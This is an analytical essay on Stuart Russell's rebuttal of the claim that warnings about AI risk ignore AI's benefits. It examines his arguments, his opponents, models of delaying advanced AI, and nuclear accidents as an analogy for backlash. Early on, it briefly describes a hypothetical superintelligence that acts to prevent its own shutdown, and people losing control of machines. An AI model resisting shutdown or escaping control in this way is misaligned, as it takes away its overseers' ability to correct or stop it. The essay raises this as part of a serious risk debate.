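# Stuart Russell on "whataboutery": the objection that talk of AI risk ignores AI's benefits

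## The objection and Russell's reply

Whataboutery is answering a point by raising a different one, usually with a question that begins "What about". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading textbook on artificial intelligence (AI), uses the word for a common reply to warnings about AI. One person mentions a risk, and another asks, "What about the benefits?" The second person is usually making the benefits objection, that people who warn about AI ignore or deny the good it can do. Russell calls this objection "precisely backwards" on pages 156 and 157 of *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on how people might keep control of advanced AI.

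In the book, Russell is concerned about machines that pursue badly specified objectives. Under what he calls the standard model of AI, people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. But people can't write down everything they care about, so a capable enough machine will do damage while pursuing exactly what they asked for. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), a magazine article he adapted from the chapter, he points to social-media algorithms that learned to get more clicks by manipulating users' preferences. He worries more about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks that matter. Such a machine would take steps to stop anyone switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. That makes the danger an existential risk, a risk of human extinction or permanent loss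 of humanity's prospects.

Russell doesn't think this outcome is likely. In a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker (Future of Life Institute, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations*, 2020), he said that people would probably get early warnings, and would then either restrict further development or work out how to make AI safe. He argued that they can't do either without talking about what might go wrong.

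In chapter 6, "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", Russell surveys the replies he has met. Some people deny the risk, saying that superhuman AI is impossible or too far off, or that the real experts aren't worried. Others offer quick fixes, such as switching the machine off or sealing it in a box. Between these he puts deflection, his name for accepting that the risk is real but arguing for doing nothing about it. Under deflection he discusses, in order, the claim that nobody can control research, whataboutery, and the advice to keep silent about the risks.

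Whataboutery fits a little awkwardly there, because both of the people Russell quotes were disputing how seriously anyone should take the risk of superintelligence, rather than accepting the risk and then dismissing it. In the magazine version, Russell uses the same quotations without the word "whataboutery" and treats them as a variant of the accusation that people who worry about AI are Luddites, which seems a better way to classify them.

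### The word and the two statements

Russell picked up the word from an adviser to a British politician. Whatever the politician had come to a public meeting to talk about, someone would ask, "What about the plight of the Palestinians?" This is looser than the usual sense, which is answering an accusation with a counter-accusation. Word Histories' *the coinage of an Irish political term* (2018) traces the word to the Troubles in Northern Ireland. In January 1974 Sean O'Conaill wrote to *The Irish Times* about "the Whatabouts", people who met every condemnation of the Provisional IRA with a list of the other side's wrongs. Three days later the columnist John Healy turned this into "whataboutery". Merriam-Webster requires a counter-accusation for the synonym "whataboutism", which it describes as "not merely the changing of a subject". Word Histories defines "whataboutery" more broadly, to include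 "raising a different issue", and Russell's use fits only this broader definition.

The label "whataboutery" slightly favours Russell's side. The benefits of AI bear directly on what to do about its risks, whereas the plight of the Palestinians has no bearing on most speeches by British politicians. Someone deciding how fast to build a technology, or how much safety work to demand first, needs to know both the benefits and the risks. The label therefore doesn't settle the question, and Russell goes on to argue the point.

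Russell first quotes Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, writing in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016. Etzioni attacked both news coverage of long-term AI risk and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had prompted much of that coverage. Etzioni had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence to arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied, of whom 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", 25% chose "never", and none expected it within ten years. Etzioni also complained that "doom-and-gloom predictions often fail to consider the potential benefits of AI", such as preventing medical errors and car accidents.

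The second is Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'* (Lui, 2017) describes a live broadcast in July 2017 in which Zuckerberg took questions from viewers. One viewer had seen an interview in which Elon Musk named AI as his largest fear. Musk had also called for swift government regulation that month. Zuckerberg replied that "if you're arguing against AI, then you're arguing against safer cars" and against better diagnosis for sick people.

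### The two reasons

Russell's first reason is that without expected benefits there would be no risk to discuss. People fund AI research and spend careers on it because they expect something good to come of it. Without that expectation, nobody would ever reach human-level AI, and the danger would never arise. Anyone who warns about advanced AI therefore already assumes that it looks valuable enough for people to build. Russell uses the same premise earlier in *Human Compatible*, on page 144, where he judges a retreat from AI research unlikely "because the benefits forgone are too great". In the Future of Life Institute debate, he claimed much greater benefits than Etzioni or Zuckerberg did. He called safer cars and fewer medical errors "a tiny, tiny footnote" next to AI that could make things like a railway to a remote village, or the training of a neurosurgeon, effectively free.

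This settles less than Russell suggests. The first reason shows that a person who warns about AI can't consistently deny that it has expected benefits. But someone can know why others are building AI and still leave the benefits out when deciding what to do about it. An argument from incentives can therefore rebut the accusation that people who warn about AI deny its benefits, but not the accusation that they neglect them, because that depends on what particular people have written.

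The second reason is that "if the risks are not successfully mitigated, there will be no benefits". Russell explained this more fully in 2020, saying that either people will reject the technology "or we won't even have a choice to reject it". The first outcome is a backlash, in which an accident turns regulators, investors or the public against AI, and people survive but go without it. In the second, people lose control of the machines and can no longer enjoy anything. Russell's example, nuclear power, illustrates only the backlash (by his count, since Chernobyl the world has commissioned new plants at about a tenth of the earlier rate). His case for the second outcome depends on the rest of the book.

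If both reasons hold, someone who cares about the benefits of AI should want people to discuss the risks, rather than object when they do.

Russell first answered Etzioni in the autumn of 2016, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, written with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale. They called the benefits objection "nonsense" and compared it to faulting nuclear engineers who study meltdowns for "failing to consider the potential benefits" of cheap electricity. They also pointed out that Bostrom, the main target of Etzioni's article, does consider the benefits. He expects that success in controlling AI would lead to "a compassionate and jubilant use of humanity's cosmic endowment".

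Neither of the two reasons appears in that piece. It uses the nuclear comparison to show that studying a failure isn't the same as opposing the technology, and mentions Chernobyl only as a warning against claiming that a powerful technology carries no risk. By 2019 Russell was also citing the nuclear industry as evidence that accidents destroy benefits, which is a historical claim and much easier to get wrong than an analogy.

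Etzioni's published response, dated 2 November 2016, did not address these arguments, including the point about nuclear engineers. He apologised for quoting an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He welcomed what he saw as agreement that scientists should assess AI risk with data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

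### Does Russell read his opponents fairly?

In the quoted sentence, Etzioni claims that gloomy predictions *often* leave out the benefits. On page 157 of *Human Compatible*, Russell presents this as the view that anyone who raises the risks is thereby ignoring the benefits, or even cancelling them out. In endnote 18 he words it more strongly, as a comment that "one cannot mention risks if one does not also mention benefits". Etzioni's quoted sentence contains no such rule. His claim is also harder to refute than the rule would be, since Bostrom's cosmic endowment is one counterexample, and one counterexample doesn't disprove a claim about what often happens. Testing the claim properly would require going through the warnings and counting how many leave out the benefits.

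Etzioni has said something close to the stronger view that Russell attributes to him, though. In a lecture a year later, *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* (2017), he repeated the computer scientist Andrew Ng's comparison of work against dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and added, "It also ignores the potential benefits." Here he was objecting to the preventive work itself. He also quoted a colleague, Eric Horvitz, as saying that the absence of AI is already killing people.

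But given the same lecture, it is hard to count Etzioni among those who argue for doing nothing. He said AI should not develop "unconstrained, unfettered". He wanted an off switch on every AI system, regulation of applications (though not of research), legal responsibility for the people who make and operate AI, and a rule that AI systems must disclose what they are. He even gave a small example of Russell's problem of badly specified objectives, in which an assistant told to reduce the load on his hard drive deletes a dataset that took years to assemble and has no backup.

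Etzioni and Russell differ less on timing than the tone of their exchange suggests. Etzioni told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a horizon of 50 or 100 years. In 2020, Russell was "reasonably confident" that superintelligence would arrive by the end of the century. They disagreed mainly about whether such a distant danger calls for work now, and about remedies. In his chapter, Russell lists the off switch among the quick fixes that won't work.

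Russell's quotation from Zuckerberg leaves out context. The World Economic Forum's *Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk have argued about the future of AI* includes more of his remarks. Just before the lines Russell uses, Zuckerberg said that technology can serve good or bad ends and that "you need to be careful about how you build it". He then objected to "people who are arguing for slowing down the process of building AI" before making the remark about safer cars. In context, "arguing against AI" looks like shorthand for arguing to slow it down. Objecting to a slowdown is a more serious position than the one Russell answers, because people do die when a life-saving technology is delayed.

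Russell could fairly reply that he wasn't proposing to slow anything down. On page 155 he writes that discussions of badly specified objectives "generally avoid proposing that AI research be curtailed". But a few pages later he recalls a 2018 workshop on what to do if superintelligence were certain to arrive within a decade. He proposed persuading developers to hold off on general-purpose agents and build a system that only answers questions. That is a kind of conditional slowdown, so Zuckerberg's objection partly applies to it.

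Some of the omissions work against Russell. In the same broadcast, Zuckerberg called people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" irresponsible. That remark objects to talk of AI risk itself, and it would have served Russell's case better than the line about cars. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk Trade Jabs Over AI* (Moscaritolo, 2017) also gives the end of the sentence that Russell cut short: Zuckerberg did not see how anyone could argue against AI "in good conscience".

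### Silence and tribalism

The next item in Russell's chapter is silence, which he calls the most extreme form of deflection. He first quotes a 2016 report by Peter Stone and colleagues for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project at Stanford University. They warned that if society approaches AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", the resulting missteps will slow AI or drive it underground, which would hold up work on making it safe. Russell's second example is Robert Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that has given a "Luddite Award" to people who warn of an AI apocalypse. Russell summarizes the message of both as "Don't mention the risks; it would be bad for funding", and answers that if nobody knew of the risks, nobody would fund or do the work of reducing them.

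The paraphrase is harsh on the AI100 panel, whose stated worry in that passage was about harm to safety research. It fits Atkinson better, though perhaps not perfectly. Russell sat on the 2015 panel where Atkinson spoke. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that Atkinson accused some of the panelists of Luddism. It also reports him saying that AI might relieve problems like world hunger, but that talking about it in "apocalyptical terms" could "turn it in the other direction". That is partly a complaint about tone, and Russell grants that there are valid questions about how to describe risks to the media.

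Pinker's version is more optimistic. Russell reports that Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, trusts the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to remove any serious risk from AI, and so thinks that calling attention to such risks does more harm than good. Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail. He compares using that culture as a reason to keep quiet to not calling an ambulance after a hit-and-run because someone else will.

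When Russell and Pinker debated in 2020, Pinker said he supported engineers anticipating failures but objected to speculation about the end of the species. He used Russell's own example against him, arguing that irrational fear had deprived the world of the benefits of nuclear power, out of all proportion to the harm the accidents did. If Pinker is right, backlash is a reason to be careful about issuing warnings as well as to prevent accidents.

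Russell blames tribalism for the tendency to hear a warning as an attack. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, people split into pro-machinists, who think the danger from machines is negligible, and anti-machinists, who think the only remedy is to destroy them all. Nobody works on keeping control. Russell believes the debates over nuclear power, genetically modified organisms and fossil fuels split in the same way. Each camp refuses to concede any point that might help the other, and treats a member who does so as a traitor. This is especially damaging on the pro-technology side, because most of the people able to fix the problem belong to it. In 2016, advisers to David Cameron, then the British prime minister, told Russell they feared that AI was heading for a fight like the one over genetically modified crops, and he thought they had a point. He argues that a physicist who worries about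 a badly designed reactor isn't "anti-physics", and that AI researchers should likewise take responsibility for the risks of their field.

Russell's account of his critics' motives is conjecture, and he offers no evidence that would separate tribal loyalty from honest disagreement. It is most persuasive when listeners hear a call for a ban that nobody has made, as he says AI researchers tend to do. It explains Zuckerberg's response less well, because he was answering a question about a man who had just asked governments to step in.

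## Does the reply hold? Arguments and models of delay

People who raise the benefits objection may mean that those who warn about AI never mention the good it could do, that warning about AI amounts to opposing it, or that lives are lost when a useful technology arrives later than it could have. Russell's two reasons answer the first two complaints fairly well, but not the third, because someone can accept both reasons and still think that waiting is a mistake.

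### Silence and hostility

People still often complain that talk of AI risk ignores AI's benefits. In *The death of humanity*, an opinion piece for *Fortune*, Stephen Messer (2026), who co-founded a technology company, argues that most people who call AI dangerous do so because danger makes them important. He thinks almost nobody is talking about the "most magical stretch of history" that he believes is about to begin.

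Russell's first reason works better against the charge that people who warn about AI deny its benefits than against the charge that they don't mention them. But it is easy to find such people who do mention the benefits. A month after Messer's piece, Geoff Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, begged the leading AI companies to stop building systems that improve themselves, but also wrote that AI "can and, I believe, will save lives". Even some forecasts of extinction include the benefits. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, attacks "AI 2027", a scenario co-written by the blogger Scott Alexander. In the ending that Pinker quotes, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, after delivering "cures for most diseases, an end to poverty".

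Russell's second reason, that unmitigated risk destroys the benefits, answers the allegation of hostility to AI. Ralston is harder to defend against it, because he does oppose building superintelligence. But he wants more of other kinds of AI, and argues that specialised systems, such as self-driving cars and the protein-structure program AlphaFold, can save lives without the danger. An optimist who disagrees with him has to argue that the largest benefits need superintelligence, which is a claim about technology and not about anyone's attitude to it.

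### How much does an unmitigated risk destroy?

Russell's claim that there will be "no benefits" is literally true only if a catastrophe leaves nobody to enjoy them. Lesser harms leave some benefits intact. For example, if a bank's AI unfairly rejects loan applicants, the drugs that other AI systems helped to discover still work.

The claim also leaves out the difference between a risk and the harm itself. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and nobody does anything about it, there is still a 90% chance of getting the benefits. A more defensible version of the second reason is that unmitigated risk reduces the expected benefits in proportion to the probability of catastrophe. This version is true but much weaker, because it gives people a reason to reduce the risk but doesn't establish how much benefit they should give up to do so.

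The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made one of the most forceful arguments against delay in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is a form of murder. His argument makes sense if AI carries no risk of catastrophe, as he believes, but if it does carry one, going ahead may also lead to deaths, and someone has to compare them with the deaths from delay.

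### A worked example

Suppose that success with advanced AI is worth 100, catastrophe is worth 0, and each year of delay subtracts 2. If developers go ahead now with a 10% probability of catastrophe, the expected value is 0.90 × 100 = 90.

If a year of safety work would cut the risk to 5%, waiting is worth 0.95 × 98 = 93.1, and developers should wait. If it would cut the risk only to 9%, waiting is worth 0.91 × 98 = 89.2, and they should go ahead. The break-even point is a risk of about 8.2%, so the year has to remove about 1.8 percentage points of risk to pay for itself. (If the risk were below 2% to begin with, a year's wait couldn't pay for itself even by removing all of it.)

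The example assumes that Russell's second reason is entirely correct, since it gives catastrophe a value of zero, but waiting can still be either better or worse than going ahead. Two people who agree about the benefits, the present risk and what a year's delay would lose can still disagree about whether to wait, because they expect different results from a year of safety work.

The example also shows that the risk doesn't have to be enormous for a delay to make sense. If the risk starts at 5%, waiting a year is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 3.1%. Lukas Gloor also argues that a pause can make sense at lower risks in *AI pause can be the best course of action*, where he objects to the idea that pausing makes sense only if the chance of ruin is above 50%. A commenter on his post replied that even at 5% it would be better to delay the pause until the danger is close. If campaigners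 demand a pause too early and nothing bad happens, people may laugh at the idea when a pause is needed.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to work out how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI's benefits. In his simpler model, each year of using AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the 1%.

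In this model, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 times a person's annual consumption, where 10 is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about 6 times annual consumption (roughly $250,000 against $40,000). That multiple rises as people get richer, so eventually the risk outweighs the benefit of further growth.

How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. Jones first assumes logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. He then assumes people are more cautious, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, so their wellbeing approaches a ceiling however rich they get. In that case they should stop after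 four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%, they shouldn't use the AI at all under either assumption.

Jones's second model treats AI as a single gamble, with all the risk at the start. If AI brings 10% growth and nothing else, the largest acceptable risk is 35% with nearly logarithmic utility and 4.9% with the more cautious assumption. Under the cautious assumption, even infinite wealth raises the acceptable risk only to 7.1%. But if AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, it rises to 29%. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, whereas people benefit less and less from additional wealth.

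This is somewhat awkward for Russell, who called safer cars and fewer medical errors a footnote next to AI that makes goods and services almost free. On Jones's more cautious assumption, abundance justifies very little risk, while saving lives can justify a lot. So Etzioni and Zuckerberg, who talked about medicine and car accidents, picked the right kind of benefit, though safer cars alone would come nowhere near halving the death rate.

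Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, so his figures apply to whether to use a dangerous AI at all, not when to use it. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024). He later found an error in the code behind his table of optimal pauses, and in August 2025 he reported that with the corrected code, a pause is the best choice in some cases.

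### Bostrom on when to launch

In 2016 Russell and Dafoe defended Bostrom as someone who did consider the benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) quantifies them, and the results are a problem for people who want to go slowly. He objects to comparing superintelligence to Russian roulette, citing Russell among those who have done so, and prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing.

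His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now alive have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If it is launched and doesn't kill everyone, he assumes they would all have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the probability that AI kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below about 97%.

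The 1,400 years account for most of that result. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to 33%. Never launching is also a weak alternative, so Bostrom then considers launching later. In his model, one person in 40 dies each year before launch, while safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. The table gives the best delay in some of the cases in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

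| Yearly cut in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits in the table come with slow or moderate progress and a high starting risk. Waits are shorter when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done, and when it is very slow, because waiting usually achieves too little to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

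Bostrom's formula gives a similar threshold for the worked example. At a risk of 10%, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work is removing more than about 2.2 percentage points of risk a year. The example's figure is 1.8, and the two are similar because losing one person in 40 each year is close to losing 2 in 100. The best wait is about 19 months if safety work halves the risk every year, but if it removes only a tenth of the risk each year, it is best to launch at once.

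Bostrom says his basic result holds under various changes to the assumptions, but some of the individual answers depend heavily on them. With a starting risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best choice is never to launch. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best choice is again to launch immediately. Nobody knows these quantities well enough to use the model to decide when to launch.

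Bostrom's practical advice is more moderate than readers might expect from the 97% figure. He recommends moving quickly until superintelligence is technically possible and then pausing before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers would learn most once they could test the real system, so a pause at that stage would improve safety more than an equally long pause earlier. In many of his scenarios, the pause would last months or a few years. He also says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

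One problem with the model is its assumption that only superintelligence can fix ageing. Bostrom concedes that if ordinary medicine found an effective treatment, people could reasonably wait much longer. Another problem is that the model averages over people whose interests conflict. Old, sick or poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. Jones similarly finds that poor people would gain more from the gamble than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

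### Whom to count

The most important assumption in Bostrom's 2026 paper is that only people now alive count. He leaves the alternative for later work. On this view extinction is bad because it kills everyone alive, and the loss of later generations does not make it worse. Many people would reject that, including many who have no particular theory of ethics but want their descendants to live on for generations.

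Bostrom himself took the other approach in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), counting everyone who might ever live. He concluded that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Galaxies will last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses roughly a billionth of what the future could contain, whereas extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk by one percentage point therefore saves about as much as a 10-million-year delay would lose.

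Both answers follow from the arithmetic in the worked example. If only people now alive count, the loss from a year's delay is about 2 out of 100, because some of them die before the benefits arrive. If all future generations count, the loss is about one ten-millionth out of 100, and almost any reduction in risk is worth waiting for. Someone who accepts Andreessen's point about lives lost to delay can still favour a long delay if they give much weight to people who don't exist yet.

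One of Jones's results seems at first to contradict this. He examines how the largest acceptable risk changes when people give more weight to the future, using the more cautious assumption and supposing that AI brings infinite wealth. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, as one would expect from *Astronomical Waste*. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from about 30% to 91%.

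This is because Jones compares using AI with never using it. If people never use it, people in every future generation live shorter lives, and that loss counts for more the more we care about future generations. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom compares getting a technology sooner with getting it later, and future generations lose hardly anything from a delay. So people who care about the distant future should be willing to accept a very long pause, but not a permanent one.

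### Would a pause ever end?

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks it would. Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. She compares people who fear a permanent halt to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She thinks people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

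Three weeks later, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argued the opposite on the same website. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* holds that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. According to wolajacy, AI advances because chips keep improving and investors keep putting in more money, a pause would frighten investors away, and restarting would be difficult. An earlier essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, points to bans on human cloning and on editing heritable human genes, which governments may never lift.

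On Bostrom's assumptions, a permanent ban would leave people now alive with 40 more years of life instead of 1,400, or about 3 on the worked example's scale of 100. A one-year pause that halves a 10% risk is then a bad bet if it has more than about a 3.4% chance of becoming permanent, and a chance that small would be hard to rule out with any confidence.

Still, wolajacy's argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If chips keep improving while investors stay away, AI gets cheaper to develop every year, and someone will eventually try again. Bostrom also warns that if hardware and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively once the pause ends, which might be more dangerous than steady progress.

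Grace may well be right that people would restart eventually. But although a 50-year halt would make almost no difference to the distant future, most adults alive today would die before it ended. Part of the disagreement about pauses may therefore be about whose lives to count.

Preparing for a slowdown doesn't require starting one. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) grants that delay has downsides for people alive today, but wants governments and companies to be able to slow down if the evidence shows that they need to. Carlsmith works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He says that opponents of any restraint who admit that survival might sometimes require it are in effect saying "our plan is to die" in those cases.

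Bostrom's version of the model with safety tests gives some support to this approach, because developers do better if they launch early when tests go well and wait when tests go badly than if they fix a date in advance. Carlsmith mainly doubts whether restraint would work in practice. Governments can track large computing centres much more easily than new algorithms, and an international agreement might concentrate power in a few hands or give authoritarian states an advantage.

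Some people who expect the most from AI now favour going more slowly. Bostrom cites a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on what AI could do for medicine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. In the worked example, a 90-day wait loses about half a point, and would make up for that by removing slightly less than half a percentage point of risk. The losses would add up if developers had to wait before every new generation of models, but each wait would also give them another chance to find problems.

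David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an established company was trying to shape the rules to its own advantage. This objection differs from Andreessen's, and Amodei can't answer it by pointing to the benefits he expects from AI. If Sacks is right, the public could wait longer for those benefits and get little safety in return. But a company can also profit from a rule that does reduce risk, so Amodei's motives don't show whether the delay would be worth it.

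## What accidents did to nuclear power and self-driving cars

Russell supports his second reason, that unmitigated risk leaves no benefits, with a historical example of lost benefits, nuclear power. In his magazine article, he writes that the accidents at Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) "severely curtailed the growth of the nuclear industry".

The accidents were very different. At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, part of a reactor core melted but very little radiation escaped. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, explosions and a fire spread fallout over much of Europe. At Fukushima, in Japan, a tsunami knocked out the backup generators and three reactors melted down.

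Growth did collapse, by roughly as much as Russell says. It is much harder to tell how much of the collapse the accidents caused.

### Checking the figures

In *Human Compatible*, Russell applies his figure of "about a tenth" to the number of plants commissioned since 1990. In the article, he applies it to net new capacity (roughly, the capacity of new plants minus that of closed ones) and compares 1991–2010 with the years just before Chernobyl.

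The article's version is right. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's annual *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025), operating capacity grew by about 25.8 gigawatts a year in 1983–85 and by 2.6 gigawatts a year in 1991–2010. (A large reactor produces about one gigawatt.) The book's version slightly overstates the fall. About 30 reactors a year joined the grid in 1983–85, and about four a year in 1991–2010, a seventh of the earlier rate.

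Both versions use a baseline that makes the decline look larger, because 1983–85 was the industry's peak. Capacity later grew at 15% of its rate over the ten years to the end of 1985. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) goes back 15 years and reports that openings fell from about 20 a year to four. Growth still collapsed, whichever baseline is used. An IAEA article on the industry's progress in 1985 projected about 370 gigawatts of capacity by 1990 if growth continued, but the world reached that level only in the late 2000s.

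Russell also lists countries that gave up nuclear power or planned to. Italy had already given it up in 1990, and Germany did so in 2023. Belgium closed three reactors in 2025, according to RenewEconomy's *Another miserable year for nuclear power as renewables surge*, but its parliament repealed the phase-out law the same year. Spain was still running seven reactors and Switzerland four at the end of 2025, according to Foro Nuclear's *Nuclear power around the world*. Taiwan, which wasn't on Russell's list, closed its last reactor in 2025.

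Other countries kept building reactors. China's nuclear output rose almost sixfold between 2010 and 2024, and the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) reports that 94% of the reactors begun in the past decade had Chinese or Russian designs.

### How much did the accidents cause?

Reactors take years to build, so the number that open in a given year mostly reflects decisions made long before. The IAEA article attributed the rapid growth of the mid-1980s to orders from the 1970s. Construction starts peaked at 43 in 1976 and fell to 23 in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island. They averaged about 16 a year in 1983–85, before Chernobyl, and three a year in 1991–2000.

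If builders had kept starting 16 reactors a year and had finished them all, openings would still have fallen from 30 a year to 16. They actually fell to about four, so by this rough calculation, slightly more than half of the drop came from the decline in construction starts before Chernobyl. Chernobyl might account for less than the rest, since starts had been falling for a decade and might have kept falling anyway. But Three Mile Island may have caused some of the earlier decline.

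The most direct attempt to measure Chernobyl's effect is a preliminary paper, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). It compares the growth in operating reactors before and after 1986 in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. After Chernobyl, these countries each added an average of 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on which other factors the analysis controlled for. That is 10 to 23 fewer reactors a year worldwide. The fall was much larger in democracies, at 0.7 to 1.2 reactors per country a year.

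Not all of this should be attributed to the accident. Every country experienced Chernobyl at the same time, so there are no unaffected countries to compare with, and the accident's effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s. Reactor openings fell from 33 in 1985 to 10 in 1990, but the typical reactor that opened in the early 1990s had taken nearly seven years to build, so most of the reactors due to open by 1990 must have been under construction before Chernobyl. The accident could have delayed some of them or led their owners to abandon them, but a shortage of new projects after 1986 can't explain why so few opened in the next four years.

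Makarin and colleagues have better evidence about how a backlash works. They matched donations from fossil-fuel companies to votes in the US Congress. These donations increased after Chernobyl, and individual politicians became more likely to vote against nuclear power after receiving more of them. Newspapers with more fossil-fuel advertising also began to print more anti-nuclear articles than other papers. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by the miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to raise other public safety issues. So the size of a backlash may depend on whether a technology has organised rivals who can use an accident against it, as well as on how bad the accident was.

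#### The American case

The case against blaming accidents is stronger for the United States. Koomey and Hultman went through the history of American reactors one by one in their 2011 article, *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. Utilities placed their last order in 1978 and eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. About 40% of all the cancellations came before 1979. The American fleet kept growing through the 1980s only because utilities were finishing old projects, so Chernobyl can't have ended a building programme that had received no new orders for eight years.

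Koomey and Hultman put more weight on economics. Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until the 1973 oil crisis, then by about 3%. Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980, which is disastrous for anyone borrowing to build something that takes a decade. Some builders had also started work with as little as 10% of the design complete. France, Germany and Britain had rising costs and delays too, without an accident like Three Mile Island. Hultman and Koomey (2013) accept in *Three Mile Island*, the published version of their argument, that fears about safety helped to turn the public against new reactors.

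Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, reply that the other 60% of cancellations came after the accident. They point out that utilities abandoned 32 reactors during construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with three before Three Mile Island. Abandoning a half-built reactor is much more expensive than dropping a plan, so this suggests that something got worse around 1979. But interest rates peaked at about the same time, and high rates would have especially hurt half-built reactors.

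To isolate the accident's effect, Poberejsky and Gex used a synthetic control, which compares the United States with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble it before the accident. They conclude that without Three Mile Island, America could have had about 200 more reactors today. That is more than twice its present fleet of about 94, and it seems too high. The mix can't account for problems that affected America more than its peers at the same time, such as its large surplus of power stations or a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to competition.

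#### Fukushima

Fukushima is a much clearer example of backlash, although Russell's "about a tenth" can't include it because his figures stop in 2010. Japan generated 280 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity in 2010 and only 4 in 2015. The high cost of building reactors doesn't explain this drop, because Japan had already built them. At the end of 2024, 19 Japanese reactors were still idle, though output had recovered to 85 terawatt-hours. Worldwide, reactor construction starts had been rising again and reached 16 in 2010, but fell to four in 2011.

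Germany also reacted quickly. Poberejsky and Gex recount that the government cancelled extensions to its reactors' licences within three days of the accident and committed three months later to phasing out nuclear power by 2022. Even there, the accident revived an earlier plan that Angela Merkel's government had been reconsidering.

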